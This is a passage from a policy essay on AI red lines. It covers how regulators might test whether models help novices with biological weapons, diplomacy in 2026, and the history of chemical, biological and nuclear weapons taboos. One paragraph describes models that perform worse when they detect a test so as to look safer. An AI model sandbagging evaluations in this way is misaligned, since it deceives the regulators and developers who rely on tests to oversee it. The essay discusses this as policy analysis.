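Suppose 100 of 1,000 people succeed without the model, and 240 of another 1,000 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 24%, or by 14 percentage points. With a 95% confidence interval, the true effect probably lies between about 11 and 17 points, so the model has crossed the line.

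A trial that large would be slow and expensive. With 50 people in each group, the same rates would mean about 5 successes without the model and 12 with it. The estimate is still 14 percentage points, but the interval now runs from roughly zero to 28, so the model might be useless to an attacker or might help far more than the rule allows.

The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the model exceeds the limit, the model passes. If the developer must show that it stays below the limit, as the IDAIS signatories would want, the model fails. But with groups of 50, even a harmless model would fail, because the interval would still reach almost 12 points if 5 people succeeded in each group. The developer would need about 70 people per group to show that the model stays below the limit, and that would be enough only if the two groups did equally well.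 A small trial thus favours whichever side does not bear the burden of proof. A regulator would probably get only small trials, given how little time companies now allow outside testers.

The choice of baseline matters almost as much. Suppose regulators compare each new model with the one before it, and three models in a row each add 4 points. None of them breaks the 10-point rule, but together they raise the success rate from 10% to 22%. If regulators instead compared each model with a world without AI, the third would break the rule. Its developer could fairly object that blocking it would prevent only the last 4 points of the increase, since the second model is already available. If someone had already published the weights of an equally capable model, blocking the third would prevent nothing. Regulators would therefore need both a fixed baseline, to measure how much danger AI has added,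 and a moving one, to measure how much a particular ban would remove.

The limit depends on how many people might attempt an attack, how much harm one attack could do and how much useful research a government is willing to lose, so biology doesn't fix it at 10 points either.

### Where the test breaks down

Dual use is the most serious problem with this rule. The trial tests skills that students also need for vaccine work, so a model that teaches laboratory biology well would fail. Because the trial measures only competence, it cannot distinguish harmful uses of those skills from legitimate ones.

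One solution is to let developers keep the ability but forbid giving strangers access to it. Testers would then try the model as customers use it, with its refusals and monitoring switched on. This works for a closed model, but testers would have to judge an open-weight model without its safeguards, since users can remove them, so the same model might be allowed as a hosted service but forbidden as a download.

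Success in the trial also overstates how many novices could carry out an attack, because participants do not have to obtain dangerous materials or avoid the police. But a trial of novices would miss a model that gave a few trained specialists a new ability. Regulators could run a separate trial for specialists, though few specialists exist and some would be reluctant to take part.

Models themselves may distort the results, since a system that performed worse when it detected a test would look safer than it was. The IDAIS list's line on deception addresses this by forbidding systems from misleading designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other lines. In practice that line has to come first, because a regulator cannot rely on tests for the others while a system's compliance with it is in doubt.

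Finally, a developer usually has to build a model before anyone can test it. The Global Call's examples include a ban on developing systems that can copy themselves without authorisation, but by the time a test finds this ability, the developer has already broken the rule and someone could steal the weights. Developers can reduce this problem by testing smaller models first and pausing training to test unfinished versions. Both methods rely on abilities appearing gradually, but some may appear suddenly.

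Many rules avoid the problem by relying on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A regulator can know these before training starts, and an inspector could check them without learning much about how the model works, which is the kind of narrow check that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control possible. *The LLM Mirage* (January 2026) argues that controls should instead track weaponisable functions, the things a system can do that someone could turn into a weapon. Size is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on specialised biological data might help an attacker more than a much larger one that mainly writes emails, but a size limit would stop only the larger one.

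The argument is stronger on where to draw the line than on how to find out who is near it, because finding out what a model can do requires the slow and uncertain testing described above. A regulator could use size to choose which general-purpose models to test, examine specialised models separately, and decide what to forbid based on the results. The IDAIS signatories suggested something similar when they asked governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

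### Has anyone met the end-of-2026 deadline?

The Global Call asked governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers also described more modest outcomes for that date. The UN General Assembly could begin work on a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement starting talks on a binding treaty.

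Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026, and they had little time left. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework within the following year. The main international texts of the autumn dealt with testing, reporting and dialogue, and none put any capability off limits.

| Date in 2026 | Text | What kind of text it is | Who is behind it |
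|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signed statement of what others should do | National leaders and the European Commission |
| 25–26 September | Plan for a US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement announced in separate statements | The United States and China |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed declaration with voluntary commitments | A few governments and about ten companies |
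| 23 November | Call for a framework within a year | Appeal | The UN Secretary-General |

The Call for Control came closest to the language of red lines. Its backers included leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not name a threshold or say what the states should do once they had met. The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

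### What the United States and China agreed

A few days before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement.

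According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China, while China's State Council called it an "AI" dialogue. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are discussing a ban on superintelligence.

In November Bessent said the US-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Discussing these would be useful groundwork for a shared threshold, but as of 17 November the session had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public explanation of who would staff the incident channel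 or what would happen after an alert.

An incident channel could still help with trust, because a government that hears promptly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The channel is a weak form of verification, though, since each side reports on itself and can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

Trump's public position also limits how far the talks can go. In the week of the summit he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." That speech might leave room for a direct deal with Beijing, but it would be hard to reconcile with a global treaty that has its own inspectors.

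### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Paris Call of 9 November went further than the September statement because companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed it and made commitments of their own. Its text, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They would support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves plenty of room to refuse. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, while stressing the benefits of open-weight development.

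The list of signatories changed after publication. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and says it remains open to others. The Dutch version, posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian text, it lists verification among the urgent priorities.

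Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions. All four are probably critical, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, to any limit on frontier AI. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the Global Call, said it lacked teeth.

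Guterres made his appeal two weeks later at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, asking for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he renewed his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A Secretary-General can put these measures on the agenda but has no power to bind states to them.

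In September, Guterres said he wanted more than promises because isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Paris Call has some of the same weaknesses, as its commitments are voluntary and several of the leading developers have not joined it.

Amodei's narrower idea, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, might win support from governments that reject anything broader. Most of them would take on few new obligations, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means. A ban on use alone would leave open the harder question of what companies may release if strangers could use it to make these weapons.

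## What did the norms against chemical and biological weapons achieve, and do they fit AI?

Nearly every state has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and advocates of AI red lines often cite them as models. But the Soviet Union secretly built up a large biological weapons programme after signing, and Syria hid part of its large chemical arsenal. Scholars also disagree about why other states gave these weapons up. If revulsion was the main reason, a taboo on AI might work too, but if generals never much wanted the weapons, the precedent is weaker.

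### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In 1899 delegates to a peace conference at The Hague banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon no country had yet developed. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The ban applied only to wars among states that had signed it, and it lapsed if a non-signatory joined the fighting.

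The ban failed its first serious test in April 1915, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. Using cylinders avoided the ban's wording about shells but still violated its purpose. The Germans argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. The Allies soon used gas too. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, describes how both sides came to embrace a weapon they had regarded as vicious.

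Although the ban on gas had been broken during the war, it helped win agreement to a new one afterwards. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas could do in the next war. Campaigners against gas made equally frightening claims, and for years hardly anyone contradicted either side. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning only its use against cities and civilians. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban instead. Delegates accepted it partly because it seemed to repeat what they had already agreed in 1899 and in the Treaty of Versailles.

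The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The protocol lets states make and stockpile these weapons, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for those states it was in effect a promise not to use these weapons first.

This history offers some encouragement to people drafting red lines for AI, because later negotiators can reaffirm a rule even after states have broken it. It also suggests that AI companies, like the gas lobby, may unintentionally build support for a ban by stressing how dangerous their models could become.

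### Why gas stayed off the battlefields of Europe

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. Both still expected a gas war and prepared for one, yet neither adopted gas as a battlefield weapon. But the Nazis murdered millions of people with poison gas in extermination camps, and Japan used gas in China.

Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, explains the restraint largely by stigma. Politicians and treaties had set gas apart as something civilised states did not use on each other, so using it would have been a major political decision, not just a choice of ammunition. In an interview with BackStory, an American history programme, Price said the public never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as it did to images of people killed by bombs. The belief that armies should never use gas also grew stronger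 the longer they went without using it.

Another answer, which gives the norm less credit, is that gas isn't much use to a good army. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, points out that a gas mask and protective suit cost less than a soldier's rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Modern armies also try to win by moving quickly, and mustard gas lingers on the ground they want to cross. Sarin clears faster, but it is expensive and spoils in storage. By this account, gas appeals mainly to weak armies fighting other weak armies, or to governments that want to terrorise civilians. The wars in which Iraq and Syria used it fit that description well.

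Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why the United States refrained from using gas in the Pacific war. Price and Tannenwald note that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, and they argue that the Americans had no gas attack to fear in return. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, adds that the Allies burned soldiers alive in such caves with flamethrowers, while some on the Allied side considered gas illegitimate for the same purpose. It is hard to find a military reason for preferring flamethrowers.

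Fear of retaliation explains more of what happened in Europe. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that it significantly influenced the German armed forces, who also lacked raw materials and had not weaponised many of their newest agents. But Price and Tannenwald list several wars, including Korea and the French war in Algeria, in which states did not use gas even though their enemies could not have retaliated with it. They also ask why governments should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which they risked and suffered on a huge scale.

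Legro starts his own explanation by comparing three methods of warfare that governments had condemned as inhumane between the world wars: gas, bombing civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Military planners thought all three useful. Restraint at sea collapsed soon after the Second World War began and restraint in the air followed, but restraint on gas lasted. If all three methods carried a stigma, stigma alone cannot explain why only one ban survived.

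Legro attributes the difference to military culture, a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. The German navy saw attacking trade as a central task for submarines, and Britain's Royal Air Force believed in winning wars with bombers. Neither country's army wanted gas. British officers had resented the civilian chemists who came with it in the First World War, and gas complicated the kind of battle they knew. German commanders relied on fast encirclement, which gas would have slowed.

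The best evidence for this is how both sides handled accidents. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Gas spread through the harbour and town. By Legro's count, the raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports and at first covered up the accident. By contrast, when German aircraft bombed London by mistake in 1940, Britain bombed Berlin.

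Price and Tannenwald would reply that military culture needs explaining too, because armies were unprepared for gas partly as a result of legal and moral opposition that had kept it from becoming an ordinary weapon. That is probably true to some extent, but many of the complaints in Legro's account have little to do with morality, and an artillery officer who thinks gas is a nuisance will avoid using it whatever he thinks of the Geneva Protocol.

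These explanations are compatible, and the war in Europe doesn't provide a clear test of which is right. Using gas would have brought retaliation and disgrace, and few generals much wanted to use it, so the stigma met relatively little resistance. A taboo on military AI or powerful models would have to restrain people who want the technology very badly. Legro's findings also suggest that public attitudes may matter no more than those of the officers and engineers who decide what a government has ready to use in a crisis.

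### From Iraq to the inspectors

The taboo protected some people better than others. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Italy's defenders said the Ethiopians had not earned "the rank of a civilized nation". Iraq used gas on a far larger scale in the 1980s, against Iranian troops and Kurds in its own territory. It denied this until the last year of the war with Iran. It then said it supported the general rule but had a right to defend itself, and in July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

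Price and Tannenwald see progress in these excuses. In the 1920s, US senator David Reed could still argue openly that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Neither Italy nor Iraq tried that argument. Their excuses, like the American ones over landmines, are evidence of a norm. But the norm did not protect the thousands of Kurds whom Iraq gassed at Halabja in 1988, and foreign governments did little at the time to punish Iraq.

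The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 went much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. To deal with dual use, the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as making medicines or plastics, and holds it in a quantity that fits that use. Members declare their relevant plants and stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. The chemical industry won limits on what inspectors could see, to protect its trade secrets. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

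Syria showed how much disarmament can depend on what a state declares. In August 2013 its army killed about 1,400 people with sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan requiring Syria to join the CWC and give up its arsenal, and the UN Security Council imposed it (Arms Control Association, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*). Inspectors supervised the removal of the stocks that Syria declared.

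That October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, describes two later attacks, with sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine on Douma in 2018, both followed by American airstrikes. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so Syria could hardly have given up all of it. In 2021 the OPCW took away Syria's vote, the first time it had done this to a member. The Assad government kept denying everything, as Price might have expected, but it had still carried out more chemical attacks.

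The hidden weapons came to light only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria had listed 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026). With the new government's help, inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that struck Ghouta. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. But Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the declaration would ever be completely accurate.

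Inspectors had been unable to confirm Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, and while Assad ruled they could do little more than report this. Their work gave other governments solid grounds for shaming and punishing Syria. In the game described earlier, inspection raised the chance of exposure, q, but the stigma, c, was still too small to deter a government fighting to survive.

### A ban without inspectors

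The norm against biological weapons rests on a treaty with much weaker machinery. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little need for them. They also saw that cheap weapons of mass killing would mainly help poorer rivals. As with gas, the weapons were easier to condemn because the armed forces could do without them.

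The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972. It bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network posing as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, worked with military laboratories on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Together they employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after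 Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

For nearly two decades, the taboo influenced Soviet officials' public statements but did not stop them from building the weapons. It may have made them less willing to use the weapons, although they also had practical reasons for caution. The prospect of shame could do little to deter development because officials expected to keep it secret, so q was close to zero.

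Without inspections, states that complied also couldn't prove it. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed the American renunciation was a trick, and the United States had no accepted way to show that it wasn't. A Soviet official who thought it was a trick would have believed he was matching a secret American programme that did not exist.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, negotiating a protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It is especially severe in biology, where a small laboratory can be used for peaceful research or weapons work and can be cleaned before inspectors arrive.

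### When civilian and military uses look alike

The "dead zone" in which Vaynman and Volpe place AI comes from their comparison of 24 military technologies on two scales. One scale measures how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship's heavy guns and armour distinguish it from a freighter, but anthrax for vaccine research looks much like anthrax for a bomb. When the uses look alike, a state needs closer inspections to catch cheating.

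The other scale is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. This affects how much an inspection reveals. Inspectors who visit an isolated nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, even though civilian reactors and bombs rely on some of the same facilities. Inspectors who examine a technology used throughout the army and economy could learn a great deal that is unrelated to the agreement. In the dead zone, military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used, so states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them.

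A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American officials could tell them apart from a distance and stopped demanding inspections, which made the first limits on these missiles much easier to negotiate.

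By contrast, armies and businesses came to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the American space shuttle to count as such a weapon.

On this account, biotechnology entered the dead zone as molecular biology spread after 1953. The BWC is the only arms control agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found there, and it has no verification system. Chemical technology was a little easier to control. Its military and civilian uses also look alike, and industry uses chemicals everywhere, but armies kept chemical weapons in a few specialised units. Inspectors could therefore visit those units without seeing much else, and negotiators mainly had to protect commercial secrets.

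Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, which seems plausible, but their evidence for this is limited. Only five of their technologies fall into this group, and they left out technologies that merely support or improve weapons, as much military AI does. They suggest agreements that limit behaviour, whose effects outsiders can see, rather than capabilities. The Geneva Protocol took this approach by banning use, which is much easier to see than a stockpile. But under such agreements, other states can respond only after the harm is done.

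### How AI compares with the older weapons

The table below combines these two scales with ratings from *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which considers chemical and biological weapons together. Those ratings are one author's judgement. The row on copying is a general comparison of the technologies.

| | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can outsiders tell military from civilian use?** | With difficulty | With difficulty | With difficulty, though some steps are partly observable | Hardly at all |
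| **How widespread is the technology?** | Throughout industry, but in few military units | Throughout medicine and industry | Confined to a few sites | Increasingly everywhere |
| **Military value** | Limited | Limited | High | Extreme, with great economic value too |
| **Substitutes** | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | Partial | None that come close |
| **Visibility to inspectors** | Declared plants are open to inspection | No inspection regime | Materials and plants can be tracked | Software is hard to see; large computing sites are partly visible |
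| **Who can make it?** | Many states and some groups | Many states and some groups | Few states | Few developers at the frontier; many people can adapt published models |
| **Cost of another copy** | Moderate, as each batch needs ingredients | Low for the organism, but making a weapon takes skill | Very high | Close to zero for a model's weights |

According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, the most important barrier to agreement is that military and economic AI cannot be separated. The history of chemical weapons suggests that a weapon's military value matters at least as much. Chemical plants are dual-use and stand in almost every country, yet states agreed to inspections, probably because they were giving up a weapon they could replace. An army that gave up AI altogether could replace it only with slower software and more people.

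Timing is another difference. The CWC came 78 years after the first large gas attack, and governments had seen what gas did before they wrote the rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* conjectures that there is less time for AI, because rules would have to be in place between the first credible signs of a dangerous ability and its deployment.

These ratings apply to AI as a whole, and a narrower category of AI can score very differently. An army that keeps its treaty promises has many uses for software that plans supply routes but none for a model that helps people spread plague. Forbidding that kind of help would have almost no effect on armed forces, although it could still hinder some medical researchers. The comparison is therefore much less discouraging for a rule about AI and biological weapons than for a general ban on military AI.

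### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that even this narrower aim is "disconnected from reality". Lewis sets three conditions for a deal: the major powers must see the same danger, agree that they need to address it, and keep the number of negotiators small. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear. Lewis doubts that AI has created one, because Russia's thinking is unclear and China seems confident that it can manage the risk without a pause. China might also join talks mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis says that in past arms talks it carefully proposed limits that would cover American weapons but not its own.

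Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. They are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and AI does not change that. Dual use also makes controls awkward. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs.

Some of the history in this argument is wrong. Lewis writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The salad bar attack was in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The subway car is presumably the 1995 attack in Tokyo, but the cult Aum Shinrikyo used sarin there, which is a chemical weapon. ACOUP puts the toll at 12 dead and about a thousand injured. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a Sudanese drug factory in 1998 as an accident that arose from evidence of biological weapons,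 but the United States hit the factory on purpose. Its evidence was a soil sample that supposedly contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, another chemical weapon.

The omissions matter more. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. In 1940 its aircraft dropped plague-carrying fleas on the city of Ningbo, causing an outbreak that killed about a hundred people, and its units later spread plague, cholera and other diseases elsewhere. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter.

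These cases support Lewis's claim that biological weapons are hard to control, but undermine the claim that this deters their use. In 1942 Japanese troops reportedly fell ill in large numbers after entering an area that their own side had contaminated. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. But the risk of infecting its own troops did not stop Japan, and it would matter even less to a cult that wanted mass death. Aum was held back by its lack of skill, and an AI model might supply that skill.

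AI's abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons have grown quickly. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reversed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though the scientists made none of them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Lewis reports that US researchers have since used AI to design new viruses, though only ones that attack bacteria.

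As Lewis says, designing a molecule or a virus is still a long way from carrying out an attack. The companies added their safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that novices could succeed. But a general-purpose model can also answer questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, so AI may reduce the practical difficulties of making weapons as well as helping to design them.

Lewis's argument about politics is stronger. His description of two governments unwilling to discuss the risk is somewhat out of date, since Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue in September, but a broad treaty with inspectors still looks unlikely. Lewis proposes a more modest next step, asking what needs to be added to existing agreements such as the BWC.

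### Extending the old norms instead of copying them

Governments could copy the chemical and biological norms by treating some kind of AI as a forbidden weapon in its own right. Or they could extend those norms by keeping AI legal but forbidding people to use it, or supply it, for making weapons that the treaties already ban. Extending the norms would be much easier for governments, because they could keep the stigma on the banned weapons without having to agree that a piece of software is as shameful as nerve gas.

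Much of the law is already in place. The BWC covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to germs designed with AI's help as well as natural ones. Its members may not help any state or group to make biological weapons, and the CWC forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" with chemical ones. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire these weapons.

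These rules are less clear about a company whose model helps somebody else to break them. Suppose a stranger uses a developer's model to grow a pathogen without the developer's knowledge. Helping someone usually means knowing roughly what they are trying to do, so the developer could say that it sold a general tool, as a publisher sells a chemistry textbook. BWC members could agree on how to interpret the rules at one of their regular review conferences. They might decide, for example, that a state fails in its duty if it lets companies offer unrestricted access to a model that has failed an agreed test. This would extend the norm by adding a duty of care to what is now mostly a ban on deliberate help.

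Countries set up the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq's gas attacks, to coordinate export controls on ingredients for chemical weapons, and later extended it to biological weapons. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) proposed adding to the controls AI models that could help someone build such weapons. The group already knows which materials and techniques are dangerous, so it could help define what models should refuse to explain. But it was designed for physical goods, and a model's answers and weights don't pass through customs. China and Russia are also not members. The Strategist doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build such a system while using export controls against China.

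Governments can also tighten controls on the physical steps that AI cannot perform by itself. They could require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders and customers, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used.

The BWC's greatest weakness is that it has no inspectors to visit laboratories, let alone test models. If it were extended to AI, each government would have to judge the companies on its own territory, and other members would have to trust its findings.

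## Do taboos hold when breaking them would pay?

Armies could usually do without chemical and biological weapons, so the norms against them met little resistance. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of a taboo. Governments have spent heavily to get them, and some have lost wars without using them.

### Why nobody has used the bomb since 1945

The usual explanation for why countries don't use nuclear weapons is deterrence, meaning that a country won't launch one if it expects one in return. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls this explanation "either wrong or incomplete", since the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. In a later book with the same title, Tannenwald examines four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons. They used them against Japan in 1945, but not in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991.

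The Korean War provides some of the best evidence for a taboo. China had no nuclear weapons when it entered the war in 1950 and drove American troops south. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have wanted to destroy it if it had no effect. But they also weighed using the bomb against the reaction it would cause. People under a full taboo would not do that, so they seem to have been restrained by something more like stigma.

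Practical problems explain much of the later restraint. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear strikes would achieve little against scattered troops in Vietnam, and that American bases would be excellent targets if the other side obtained nuclear weapons. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces, and learned that seriously damaging one division spread across the desert would take many weapons.

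Prudence and the taboo are also hard to separate. A president who fears losing allies is being prudent, but the allies would leave only because they consider the act abhorrent. Tannenwald accepts that rationalists can explain a taboo as a sensible convention about weapons that nobody can defend against.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has not settled whether the nuclear taboo holds when breaking it would bring an advantage. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia suffered serious defeats in the autumn of 2022. President Putin made nuclear threats but did not carry them out. The United States had warned of catastrophic consequences, and China's president had publicly opposed using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. Either could have influenced Putin, as could doubts about what a nuclear strike would achieve on a long front line.

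### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about thirty have at some point explored acquiring them. Nearly every state has joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

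Norms are part of the reason some countries did not build nuclear weapons. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s, and opposition within the governing party helped to end it. But Swedish leaders also worried about the cost and had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union. West Germany and Japan could rely on formal American guarantees, which made having their own bomb less valuable.

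The United States had to press some allies harder. In the mid-1970s it pushed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and put the alliance at stake. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a secret nuclear weapons programme after a senior Taiwanese scientist passed information to the CIA. Both governments felt threatened by a neighbour, which gave them strong reason to want a bomb, but they depended on American protection and had even more reason not to anger Washington.

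Physical controls slowed countries that outsiders could not persuade. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants that inspectors can visit. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test, the main exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Governments have also used force, with mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme.

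No one can say exactly how much each of these mattered, because most states faced several at once. The norm seems to have worked best on countries that felt fairly safe and had little to gain from a bomb beyond prestige. It did much less to stop Pakistan or North Korea, whose governments thought their survival was at stake. The treaty also made restraint safer by giving states some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too. The small number of nuclear states is somewhat encouraging for advocates of an AI taboo, but much of that success depended on materials that inspectors could count and on a superpower that could protect states in return for their restraint.

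### When Americans would accept a nuclear strike

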